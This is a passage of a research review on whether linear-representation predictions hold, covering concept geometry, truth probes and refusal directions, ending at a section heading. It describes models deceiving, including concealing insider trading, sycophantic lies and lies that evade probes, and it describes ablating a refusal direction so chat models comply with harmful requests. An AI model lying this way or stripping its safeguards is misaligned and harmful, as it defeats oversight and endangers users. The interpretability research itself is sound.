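In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on categories for which the theory doesn't predict this geometry. They had ChatGPT make up five random categories of about a hundred unrelated words each. One, listed in an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, starts with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". The plots for these categories looked much like the plots for animals, with the same right angles and polytopes. So did plots made with random unembedding vectors from an untrained model. Researchers have since applied this last check to sparse autoencoders.

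Part of the explanation is that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The dot product of two random unit vectors, which equals the cosine of the angle between them, is a sum of n products, one per dimension. These are as likely to be negative as positive, so they mostly cancel. The cosine has an average of 0 and a variance of 1/n, so its typical size is about 1/√n. That is 0.71 in two dimensions but 0.022 in Gemma-2B's 2,048, where about 95% of random pairs are within 2.5 degrees of a right angle. Whitening adds to this effect by removing the directions that many word vectors share.

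Golechha and colleagues give an example with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, whose whitened vectors are all perpendicular and have length one. They declare that a, b and c are "bleggs", that a is a "lant" and that b is a "nant". Under the rule for lengths in the 2024 theory, blegg = (a + b + c)/3, lant = a and nant = b. Then

blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

blegg · (lant − nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

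Both relations hold, although the categories are meaningless. (The first holds only with a division by 3, which Golechha and colleagues leave out.) Gemma has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be exactly perpendicular, but Golechha and colleagues argue that the relations should still hold approximately by default.

The polytopes are even easier to get. Any four points that do not lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron, and random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never lie in one plane. The experiment would have found a polytope whatever the model had learned. The stricter claim that each category's words cluster tightly at its corner could turn out to be false. A commenter on the earlier critique tried random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and also found polytopes, though smaller than those for the animals.

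Musgrave argued that it matters whether a rival view shares the prediction, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose nearly perpendicular vectors have a probability of 0.95 under the hypothesis. If they also have a probability of 0.95 under the rival view, that most vectors look like this anyway, then observing them doesn't change the odds between the two views. If the probability under the rival view were 0.05, the same observation would multiply the odds in favour of the hypothesis by 19. A control experiment is useful for the same reason, but only if the pattern could be absent from it.

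### A control that could fail

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* tested emotions as well as nonsense categories. It found that words for joy scored about zero on the sadness direction, and argued that opposites should score below zero. However, the theory predicts a score of zero for any word outside a category. As part of a reply in the comments on the paper, one of the 2024 paper's authors estimated a joy vector directly. Its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, and the cosine between the sadness vector and the difference of the two was 0.68. Neither pair is close to perpendicular, so this example is only weak evidence against the theory.

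The author agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and said that a revised version of the paper included them. The most relevant baselines measure the cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors. This cosine should be 0.

In one control, Park and colleagues replaced the true parent with a random concept, and the cosine between (child − parent) and the parent was far from 0. We should expect this if random vectors are nearly perpendicular, because the cosine is −0.71 when child and parent are perpendicular and equally long. To get 0, the child's vector must contain the parent's. High dimensions alone therefore can't explain why the cosine is near 0 for true parents, though they could explain why "animal" is perpendicular to "bird − mammal".

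Another control shuffled the word vectors, as before. The cosine stayed close to 0 even though the shuffled categories are nonsense, which supports the critics. As in the blegg example, this happens because every word in the child category is also in the parent category, so the two estimates share data.

To remove this overlap, Park and colleagues estimated each concept from a random 70% of its words, drawn separately for each concept. In the six-token example, if we estimate "blegg" from b and c alone, we get (b + c)/2, and the first relation gives −1/2 instead of 0. Real categories should be less sensitive to the choice of words, because "dog" resembles other animals even if it is not in the sample for "animal".

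| Vectors used | All words | Separate 70% samples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | near 0 | near 0 |
| Shuffled among words | near 0 | about −0.2 |
| Original, with a random parent | far from 0 | far from 0 |

*Cosine between the parent's vector and the difference between child and parent, for WordNet nouns in Gemma-2B.*

With separate samples, the original vectors passed and the shuffled ones failed by a margin of about nine times the typical cosine of two random vectors. This is the best evidence in the dispute, and the longer version of the critique does not discuss it.

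Park and colleagues published the theorem in June 2024, before they added this control, so the prediction preceded a test that could have shown it was wrong. They report largely similar results for a second model, LLaMA-3-8B. The hierarchy prediction is *confirmed in part*. The parent–child relation held up in a demanding test, but the perpendicular differences between siblings have mostly been tested in ways that would also give positive results for nonsense. The polytopes are not a confirmed prediction, because the test could not have contradicted them.

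The evidence also covers only the last step of the model and single-token words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method cannot handle Babe Ruth being a baseball player, because his name takes several tokens. It also extends the study of hierarchies to intermediate layers. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) explains the geometry differently. It uses statistics on which words appear near one another to derive that the main directions of variation should separate a hierarchy from coarse divisions to fine ones, and finds this pattern in both word vectors and language models. It calls the hierarchical geometry "real and robust" but argues that it need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions. If that is right, even a good test that found the geometry would be weaker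 evidence for Park and colleagues' theory than it first seems.

### Why training might produce directions

Park and colleagues assumed that concepts have directions and proved what follows. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, tried to derive the directions from next-token training. In their simplified model of language, a text determines some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is about royalty but not its gender, so the word may be "king" or "queen".

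Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why a concept should get a single direction. First, if the odds of male against female are the same in every context that leaves gender open, the differences between the vectors for male and female words must be parallel, at least within the space that those contexts span. Second, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, favours a single direction. When a context settles the gender, the wrong word should have a probability of zero, which would require an infinitely large difference in dot products. Gradient descent keeps pushing towards that limit, and they prove for a simplified part of the training problem that it pushes the differences for all the word pairs in the same direction. With suitable starting values, it also aligns the differences between contexts with the differences between words.

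In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between the difference vectors for one concept was at least 0.97. The vectors for different concepts were also nearly perpendicular, even when the concepts were statistically dependent. The theorem about perpendicular concepts does not cover that case, so, as with the nonsense categories, the pattern appeared where the theorem did not predict it.

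Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that earlier papers had already found linear and perpendicular representations in language models, so their derivation explains these after the fact. The alignment between contexts and words was new. They tested it on LLaMA-2 using passages from books in two languages. They compared the average difference between the two versions, such as French and Spanish, with the 27 word directions of Park and colleagues. The French–Spanish word direction matched best, followed by the other three language directions. The cosines were much lower than in the simulations, which they attribute to the complexity of language and to concepts that may need more than one dimension. The test could have failed, and the ranking is a success for the theory. But no earlier record of the forecast has turned up, so the verdict is again *no advance prediction found*.

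Hernandez and colleagues found linear representations for only some of the relations a model knows, although we might expect them for every relation if training favours linear representations. For relations such as the one between a musician and an instrument, they tested whether a single linear map, o ≈ Ws + b, could take the model's activation s for "Miles Davis" to the final activation o from which it predicts "trumpet". According to *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025), this worked for over 80% of entities when the relation was a country's largest city, but for less than 30% when it was a star's constellation.

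Merullo and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how often the two terms appear together in the training data. A 2019 study had already linked frequency to linear structure in word vectors. They counted appearances of about 10,000 terms in the roughly two trillion tokens used to train OLMo, an open model. They also measured how often an edit based on the linear map changed the model's answer to another example's answer, such as from "trumpet" to "guitar".

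The success of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the two terms appeared together. Average success exceeded 90% once the terms had appeared together more than about 2,000 times for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 4,400 times for a smaller version and 1,100 times for another model, GPT-J. These thresholds held at every stage of training tested. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. The larger OLMo answered 84% of questions about them correctly when given a few examples, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. The model evidently recalls many of these facts in a way the linear map does not capture.

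The uneven results across relations were known before Merullo and colleagues proposed frequency as the cause, but the frequency counts were not yet known and could have shown no correlation. Nobody predicted the thresholds, which the researchers took from the data. They also tested a formula on relations and a model that had not been used to fit it. The formula, fitted to OLMo, estimated how often a word had appeared in GPT-J's training data from the quality of GPT-J's linear maps, its answer probabilities and its accuracy. The estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a formula without the linear measurements. When the formula was fitted to GPT-J and tested on OLMo, the advantage was smaller, at 49% against 41%.

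The frequency hypothesis appears in the same paper as its test, so its verdict as a dated forecast is *no advance prediction found*. The evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for the polytopes, but it is only a correlation. Accuracy on a relation also rises with frequency, so frequent facts may be better learned in every respect. Training two models on the same facts at different frequencies would separate these possibilities more cleanly.

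## Do truth probes work on datasets they were not trained on?

Park and colleagues made predictions about the angles between concepts, but a simpler prediction concerns truth alone. If a language model represents truth along one direction, a probe trained to find it using statements about cities should also work on arithmetic, negated sentences and unfamiliar topics. Such a probe would also be useful because it might reveal that a model had worked out the right answer while writing a wrong one.

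### The expectation and its extra assumptions

The earliest clear statement of this expectation found so far is from December 2022. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched for a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. They suggested, based on their results, that models may have "a task-agnostic representation related to what is true".

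Burns connected this idea to the linear representation hypothesis, citing Olah's slogan that features correspond to directions and the king and queen example of word vector arithmetic. He also argued that truth is useful for a model to represent, because a text that has been accurate so far will probably stay accurate. He predicted that future models would represent truth mostly linearly, even for questions whose answers no human knows. That prediction is hard to test because there are no known answers to check against.

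The linear representation hypothesis does not by itself imply that a truth probe will work on new data. Burns and colleagues noted that the model must also be able to evaluate whether an input is true, and must actually do so. For the probe to transfer, the model must use the same direction for every kind of statement. The training data must also contain no other property that correlates with truth, because the probe may learn that property instead, which has caused much of the difficulty with transfer.

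### A probe trained without labels

Burns and colleagues wanted a method that needed no human labels, and they called it contrast-consistent search. For each yes-or-no question they wrote one version ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No", so that exactly one of the two was true. They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions, and did the same for "No", to stop the probe from simply reading the last word. A linear probe then turned the two activations into probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimised

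(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give 0.

The tests covered ten datasets, from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. The method's accuracy, averaged over five models, was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets.

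The 2022 transfer test is weaker evidence for a general truth direction than it looks, because its scoring was lenient. The training loss is the same if "true" and "false" are swapped, so Burns and colleagues scored each test set both ways and kept the better result. A direction that reversed on a new task and got 30% right would therefore be scored as 70%. Later experiments found such reversals, which the 2022 test could not have detected.

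A deeper problem is that arbitrary features can satisfy the method's conditions, as Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any property of the question. For example, it could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't. The paper's experiments also showed that unsupervised probes sometimes learn another prominent feature instead of knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method implicitly assumes truth is the most prominent feature left after the subtraction, but the consistency conditions don't guarantee this.

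### New topics

Probes trained with labels avoid this problem. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 short statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They trained a classifier on a model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71% for Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7b. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% with activations from BERT, an older language model. They chose the best layer using these same scores, which inflates the figures slightly.

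Their classifier had three hidden layers, so the result shows that information about truth carries over to new topics, but not that a single direction represents it. Accuracy was lower, between 56% and 64%, on 245 sentences that OPT had generated. Some of those sentences were hard to judge. Three people marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, although Azaria and Mitchell note that it is true in winter.

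Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used linear probes on Meta's LLaMA-2 models and also found that they transferred between datasets. A probe could succeed by detecting wording rather than truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this by training classifiers on the words of the statements alone. These classifiers performed close to chance on most truth datasets, so wording doesn't explain the probes' success within those datasets.

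*Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer of a linear lie probe between geography, science and history in a small Qwen model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because each subject had only 12 facts, and the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, which the probe may have learned to recognise.

The prediction is *confirmed* for new topics when the statements are short, factual and of the same form. Accuracy varies by topic, and with LLaMA-2-7b, Azaria and Mitchell got 92% for cities but 69% for chemical elements. They suspect that these models' training data contains more about cities. If so, the lower score for elements reflects gaps in what the model learned rather than a missing truth direction.

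### Negated statements

A truth probe should extend easily to negated sentences, because negation changes one word and reverses the sentence's truth value. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for the larger LLaMA-30b and tested it on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
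|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, other topics | Plain scientific facts | 81–83% |
| Plain statements, other topics | Negated scientific facts | 37–41% |
| Plain statements, all topics, plus negated company statements | Negated scientific facts | 53–60% |
| Plain statements, other topics | Plain company statements | 72–77% |
| Plain statements, other topics | Negated company statements | 43–56% |
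| Plain statements, all topics, plus negated scientific facts | Negated company statements | 57–63% |

*Range over three late layers of LLaMA-30b. About half of the negated statements are true.*

The probes did worse than guessing on negated scientific facts. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes were probably detecting some other feature that correlated with truth in the training data, rather than a representation of truth.

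Marks and Tegmark offered a less pessimistic explanation. The model may represent both truth and how closely the words in a statement are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, whether the statement is "Paris is in France", which is true, or "Paris is not in France", which is false. This association therefore goes with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. A probe trained on plain statements can't separate truth from association, so it learns a mixture of both.

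A small calculation shows what happens next. Let y be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let n be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The association between the words is then y × n. Suppose the model writes truth along a unit vector t, and the association along a perpendicular unit vector u with relative strength k:

x = y t + k y n u.

For plain statements n = 1, so x = y(t + ku), and the difference of means points along t + ku. For negated statements x = y(t − ku). The probe's reading on a negated statement is therefore

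y(t − ku) · (t + ku) = y(1 − k²).

If k = 0.5, the reading is 0.75y and the probe is always right. If k = 1, the reading is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If k = 2, the reading is −3y and the probe is always wrong, even though the truth direction t is still present. With noise in the activations, accuracy would fall between these extremes.

The same formula suggests why adding some negated examples helped Levinstein and Herrmann so little. If a fraction q of the training statements are negated, the difference of means points along t + k(1 − 2q)u. Only at q = 0.5 does the association drop out. To test negated facts, they had added 550 negated statements to more than 16,000 plain ones, or about 3%. (Their classifier was non-linear, so the formula is only a rough guide to it.)

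Comparisons of numbers behave in the same way. "Sixty is larger than fifty" is true and "Sixty is smaller than fifty" is false, though the numbers appear in the same order. *How High Is 0.6?* cites Marks and Tegmark's scores for probes trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements. Accuracy was 7% for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and 55% for the 70-billion-parameter version. A classifier given only the wording got 0%, because whatever it had learned about the numbers was now backwards. So 55%, though barely above guessing, is far above what the wording alone would give.

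### Does a second direction rescue the prediction?

Bürger and colleagues (2024) generalized this kind of explanation in *Truth is Universal*. They proposed that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace. One direction marks truth in general, and the other marks truth with a sign that flips under negation (t and u in the calculation above). By training on plain and negated statements together, a researcher can separate the two directions and keep only the first. They report that their classifier distinguishes simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detects more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

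This account was built to explain already known failures, so its fit to the negation results was not a prediction. The results on more complex lies are better evidence for it, because they did not follow from the negation failures.

The second direction is compatible with the one-dimensional form of the linear hypothesis. A multidimensional feature can't be split into independent single directions, but this two-dimensional subspace splits into two, each with its own meaning. The second direction does change the original prediction, which was that a probe trained on one sort of statement would work on others. On the new account, a probe often shouldn't generalize this way unless its training data contains both sorts.

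*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that transfer also depends on the layer being probed. It trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on the negated versions. It measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. By layer 4, the probes were nearly perfect on statements without negation. On negated statements, their AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they scored the false statement higher in almost every pair. Probes in the middle layers transferred well.

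The formula gives this result if k is large in early layers and small in later ones. The model would first represent which words go together, then combine that with the "not". Scores on plain statements don't reveal this difference because they are high in both early and later layers.

For negation, the prediction is *confirmed in part*. Probes trained on plain statements transfer to negated ones in some layers but fail completely in others, and nobody predicted which layers would fail.

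### Truth and the exclusive-or problem

The sign-flipping direction is an exclusive or (XOR) of truth and negation, like disc colour in Othello-GPT. In January 2024, Sam Marks found that such XORs may be far more common in language models than expected.

The question came up in a dispute about Farquhar and colleagues' paper. To reach zero loss with the animal property, a probe must give opposite answers to the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question, which requires the XOR of "mentions an animal" and "ends in Yes". A linear probe can read this XOR only if the model represents it along a third direction. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind suggested that models often represent such combinations. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, thought the claim absurd and set out to refute it.

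Marks took statements about cities and their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could detect the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains not" almost perfectly, although this XOR seems to have no use. Every other pair of properties he tried gave a similar result, and he conceded that Shah had been right.

This should make probes generalize very poorly. Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on statements about geography. "True" and "true XOR about geography" then carry the same information, so the probe learns an equal mixture of the two directions if both are equally strong. On other topics, the second direction's relationship to truth reverses, so the two cancel and the probe performs at chance, as in the earlier calculation with k = 1. The same argument applies to every feature, however irrelevant,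 that is constant in the training data but changes in the test data. Adding negated sentences to the training set fixes the problem for only one such feature, whether a sentence is negated.

Marks also pointed out that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features have 1,013 possible XORs of two or more of them, and a model would presumably not use capacity to represent them all.

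In practice, probes often transfer reasonably well. Marks's truth probe worked on "Bob" statements after training on "Alice" statements, though transfer from plain to negated statements was poor. He said he had evidence for both A and B, but also an argument that A implies not-B.

Shah replied that the basic features are probably stronger than their combinations. If the XOR direction has half the strength of the truth direction, the reading after a reversal is still 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 of y, and the probe gets everything right. The danger does not disappear, however, because several features can change at once. With perpendicular directions of strengths k₁, k₂ and so on, the reading is

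y(1 − k₁² − k₂² − …).

Ten reversed combinations of strength 0.3 leave 0.1y, and twelve leave −0.08y. On this account, transfer should gradually worsen as the test data becomes less like the training data, which Marks says is the usual pattern.

Other replies tried to explain why the combinations exist. One commenter on Marks's post suggested that when the same attention heads help compute two features, the features interfere with each other, so each comes out slightly differently when the other is present and a probe can pick up the difference. Another commenter ran random networks on artificial data and found that XORs became readable only when the input repeated the same features many times. Marks had shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, which left both words readable but not their XOR. This suggests that the combinations come from something the model learned, not from the architecture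 alone.

The finding may not be general. A commenter tested a different model on two properties, "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and got over 90% accuracy on each but at most 75% on their XOR. A linear probe can reach 75% without a third direction for the XOR, so this is no evidence of one. The commenter had low confidence in the result. In the very small Pythia-70m, others found XOR accuracy above 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training.

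When a linear probe can read XORs of features from a model's activations, the probe's success is weaker evidence that the model represents truth. Marks gives the example of film reviews, each followed by a claim about its sentiment. A probe could do quite well by using the XOR of "the review contains *great*" and "the claim contains *positive*", without using any representation of truth. He suspected that contrast-consistent search had worked on the small models of 2022 for this reason.

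The practical lesson is to vary everything in the training data except truth, and a recent result on deception fits this advice. Kumar (2026) reports in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* that probes with AUROC scores above 0.96 on clean data became fragile when the data changed. After he trained them on text in varied styles, their AUROC averaged about 0.98 on styles left out of training.

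### New tasks

A new task changes a probe's inputs more than a new topic does. They may change from statements to questions, or from facts to conversation. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to tell a model's correct answers from its mistakes and found that the classifiers for different tasks had little in common.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reached a similar result with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, where guessing would score 0.5. New probes trained on each dataset worked, so the information was present but lay along other directions. Training on three datasets and testing on another improved scores for all five instruction-tuned models. For Qwen2-7B, scores rose by 31 points on science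 questions and 28 on common-sense questions.

The most detailed comparison is in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which used Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth transferred well to the other four, and to some of the existing honesty tests. The exceptions were two further datasets, one of sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and one of lies in a setting that inverts the usual expectation of a true answer. Probes trained on either dataset did not transfer to the five types, and those trained on the second scored about 0.28, well below chance. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one.

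Joint training would succeed even if every task had its own, unrelated truth direction, so that last result does not establish that the model has a general one. Suppose the first task puts truth along (1, 0, 0), the second along (0, 1, 0) and the third along (0, 0, 1). The vector (1, 1, 0) then separates true from false perfectly on each of the first two tasks but is useless on the third. Only a test on a task left out of the training can distinguish a shared direction from a sum of separate ones. The gains in *The Confidence Manifold* are therefore more informative, though the scores still depend heavily on the model.

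Chat training seems to be one reason the directions differ. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes transferred much better between sycophancy and the five types of truth in base models, which are trained only to predict text, than in the chat models made from them.

Probes can also fail when the format changes. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on statements or short conversations did very poorly on longer conversations unless the lie came at the very end. Adding a fixed closing sentence that asked the model to think about truth and lies in the conversation improved the results considerably. Burns and colleagues had warned that a probe can work only if the model is actively evaluating the truth of its input, and the closing sentence may have prompted the model to do so.

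The prediction is *confirmed in part* for new tasks. Probes transfer well between some types of truth, probably better than someone who believed in wholly separate directions would have expected. But the 2022 suggestion was that the representation does not depend on the task, and a probe trained on one task is often useless on another or gets true and false backwards.

### Lies told on purpose

Burns and colleagues hoped that someone would eventually test such probes on models that lie, and warned that the method might need changes first. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest behaviour in Llama-3.3-70B. The probes separated honest from deceptive responses almost perfectly in more realistic scenarios, such as one in which the model conceals insider trading, but the researchers judged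 them insufficient as a robust defence.

Later tests support that caution. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared four lie detectors, including one from Apollo Research, where Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues worked. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models when prompts told the models to lie. Cooney also trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed, as judged from their written reasoning. On these, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the written reasoning stayed at 82%, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning.

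Prompted lies may be easier to detect because a probe can pick up on the prompt. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Bürger, who had proposed the two-dimensional subspace, was a co-author. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same character. Those answers share a prompt, so a probe cannot tell them apart by recognising the instruction to play a role.

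These failures are clearer evidence against lie detectors than against a truth direction. A model playing a conspiracy theorist might represent what is true, what the character thinks is true, or both, and the linear hypothesis doesn't predict which a probe will find. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) also found that some models can reliably mislead without saying anything false, so even a perfect truth probe would have no false statement to detect.

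## Does a model's refusal depend on a single direction?

Researchers studying refusal more often test whether interfering with a direction changes a model's behaviour, whereas most work on truth tests whether a probe can read something from the model's activations. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and in 2024 researchers reported that this behaviour depended on a single direction in each of the 13 models they tested.

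### Did anyone predict it?

Nobody seems to have publicly claimed that a single direction controls refusal in general before there were results to support it. In 2023, Nina Panickssery, later a co-author of the 2024 paper, posted *Red teaming language models via activation engineering*. She subtracted a "refusal" vector from the activations of Llama-2-7b-chat, and the model answered some questions that it normally declines. Her hypothesis, which concerned safety testing, was that if changing a model's activations easily brings out bad behaviour, some prompt could probably do the same. She did not make the broader claim about refusal. In a later 2023 study, she and others found that steering changed a model's multiple-choice answers but did not stop it refusing in open-ended replies.

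*Representation Engineering* (2023), by Zou and colleagues, found directions in the chat model Vicuna 13B that separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding such a direction raised refusals of harmless requests by 8 percentage points. But when extra text in a harmful request got the model to comply, the request still scored as harmful along these directions, so they did not predict refusal. After the 2024 result was first reported, one of Zou's co-authors argued that their paper had already shown it. Andy Arditi, who led the 2024 work, replied that the paper did not report stopping the model from refusing, and that its accompanying code did so for only one prompt on one model. On either account, the 2023 work was an earlier finding, not a prediction.

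The closest thing to a forecast is Arditi's interim post *Refusal mechanisms* (December 2023), also on Llama-2-7b-chat. It proposed that the model computes a harmfulness feature in its early to middle layers, and that later layers produce a refusal if this feature is active. If so, removing the feature should stop refusals, but this doesn't require the feature to be a single direction or other models to work the same way. The post already reported that adding one direction could cause refusals and subtracting it could suppress them.

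The direction in *Refusal mechanisms* was an average over six attention heads. A commenter on the paper expected a more complicated mechanism, suspecting that the heads represented different subcategories of harm, which the model combined.

In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview posted that April, Arditi (2024) hypothesized that a single intermediate feature is instrumental in refusals of a wide range of harmful prompts. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal and injecting it should cause refusal. The same post reported tests of both predictions, so the hypothesis was published together with its results. The team had first tried to trace a circuit of individual components, but changed approach when that gave little insight.

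### Removing and adding the direction

The full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), covered open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers took the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, then ablated that direction. In the preview's tests on 100 requests from ten categories of harm, refusals fell sharply across model families and sizes. One early reader put the share of refusals that remained at 2% to 7%.

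Adding the direction caused refusals. One model declined to list books about machine learning because doing so would be "unethical and potentially harmful". In the preview, Arditi's team had chosen each model's direction only for how well removing it stopped refusals, using separate requests. The effect of adding it was therefore use-novel evidence in Worrall's sense, although the team did not find it surprising given earlier work.

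According to *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025), Arditi and colleagues found that removing the direction had little effect on standard tests of ability, except for the misconception questions in TruthfulQA. General damage to the models would have made the drop in refusals weak evidence about how they represent refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues measured the TruthfulQA loss in seven models, where scores fell by 3.0 to 8.3 points. When they searched for directions by optimisation, with a penalty for changing the model's replies to harmless requests, the average loss was 40% smaller. Some of the damage therefore came from an imprecise direction and not from the loss of refusal itself.

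The direction also seems to be shared across languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) took refusal directions from three languages other than English and removed each from three models. The models then complied with about 90% or more of harmful requests in the other languages for which their safety training was effective, whichever language the direction came from. Safety training was not effective in Yoruba, where one model's compliance rose from about 58% to over 90%. This suggests that the direction represents something more abstract than the wording of a request.

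*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that refusal directions from English and Belarusian worked in all four languages tested, but those from Bashkir and Tajik had no measurable effect, even in Bashkir and Tajik. The paper attributes this to safety training barely carrying over to those two languages, which leaves the directions extracted from them too weak or noisy. If so, the method failed to find the refusal direction in these languages, and the result does not show that they have a different one.

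There is strong evidence that one direction is enough to control refusals of harmful requests. But the verdict on sufficiency is *no advance prediction found*, because no earlier statement of the claim has turned up.

### Why one direction can be enough without being the only one

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as necessary for refusal, because removing it stops refusals, and sufficient, because adding it causes them. Two different directions can both pass these tests if one produces refusal by activating the other, so the results don't show that the model represents refusal along this direction alone.

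Suppose a model first represents a request's harmfulness along a direction h. A later layer copies that value to another direction, r, which represents the decision to refuse. The last layers then produce a refusal if the value along r is above 0.5.

| Request | Intervention | Value along h | Value along r | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | none | 1 | 1 | refuses |
| Harmful | remove h | 0 | 0 | complies |
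| Harmful | remove r | 1 | 0 | complies |
| Harmless | none | 0 | 0 | complies |
| Harmless | add h | 1 | 1 | refuses |
| Harmless | add r | 0 | 1 | refuses |

Both tests would succeed for a researcher who had found only h or only r. Either researcher could correctly report that a single direction controls refusal, but would be wrong to conclude that no other direction does. The first step could also use many directions, such as one for violence and one for fraud, that all feed into r.

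The tests rule out some arrangements, such as a model having two independent refusal signals, either of which is enough to make it refuse. Such a model would still refuse after one signal was removed.

The third row is the most informative because the model complies even though it still represents the request as harmful. A researcher who looked only at the response would miss this.

### Harmfulness without refusal

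Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence of such a chain in three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. They looked at activations at the end of the user's request and after the formatting tokens between the request and the reply. The useful cases were the models' mistakes, where they had accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones. At the end of the request, activations for the accepted harmful requests mostly resembled those for other harmful requests. After the formatting tokens, they resembled those for other accepted requests. Activations for the refused harmless requests mostly resembled those for other harmless requests at the first position and those for other refused requests at the second.

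Zhao and colleagues then took a difference of means at each point to get a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the average cosine between the two was about 0.1. This low value alone is weak evidence that the concepts are separate, since random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular.

The interventions are better evidence. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%, so both directions pass the addition test, as h and r do in the table. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. To separate the two directions, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". A model that judged a request harmful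 would now have to give the agreeable answer, "Certainly".

Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests moved the answers from "No" towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The two directions clearly have different effects. The results are weaker evidence for Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement. That direction may directly make the word "No" more likely, which would hide any change in judgement.

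Arditi's preview had left room for this, warning that its "refusal directions" might really represent harm, danger or something with no clear meaning.

### Cones of refusal directions

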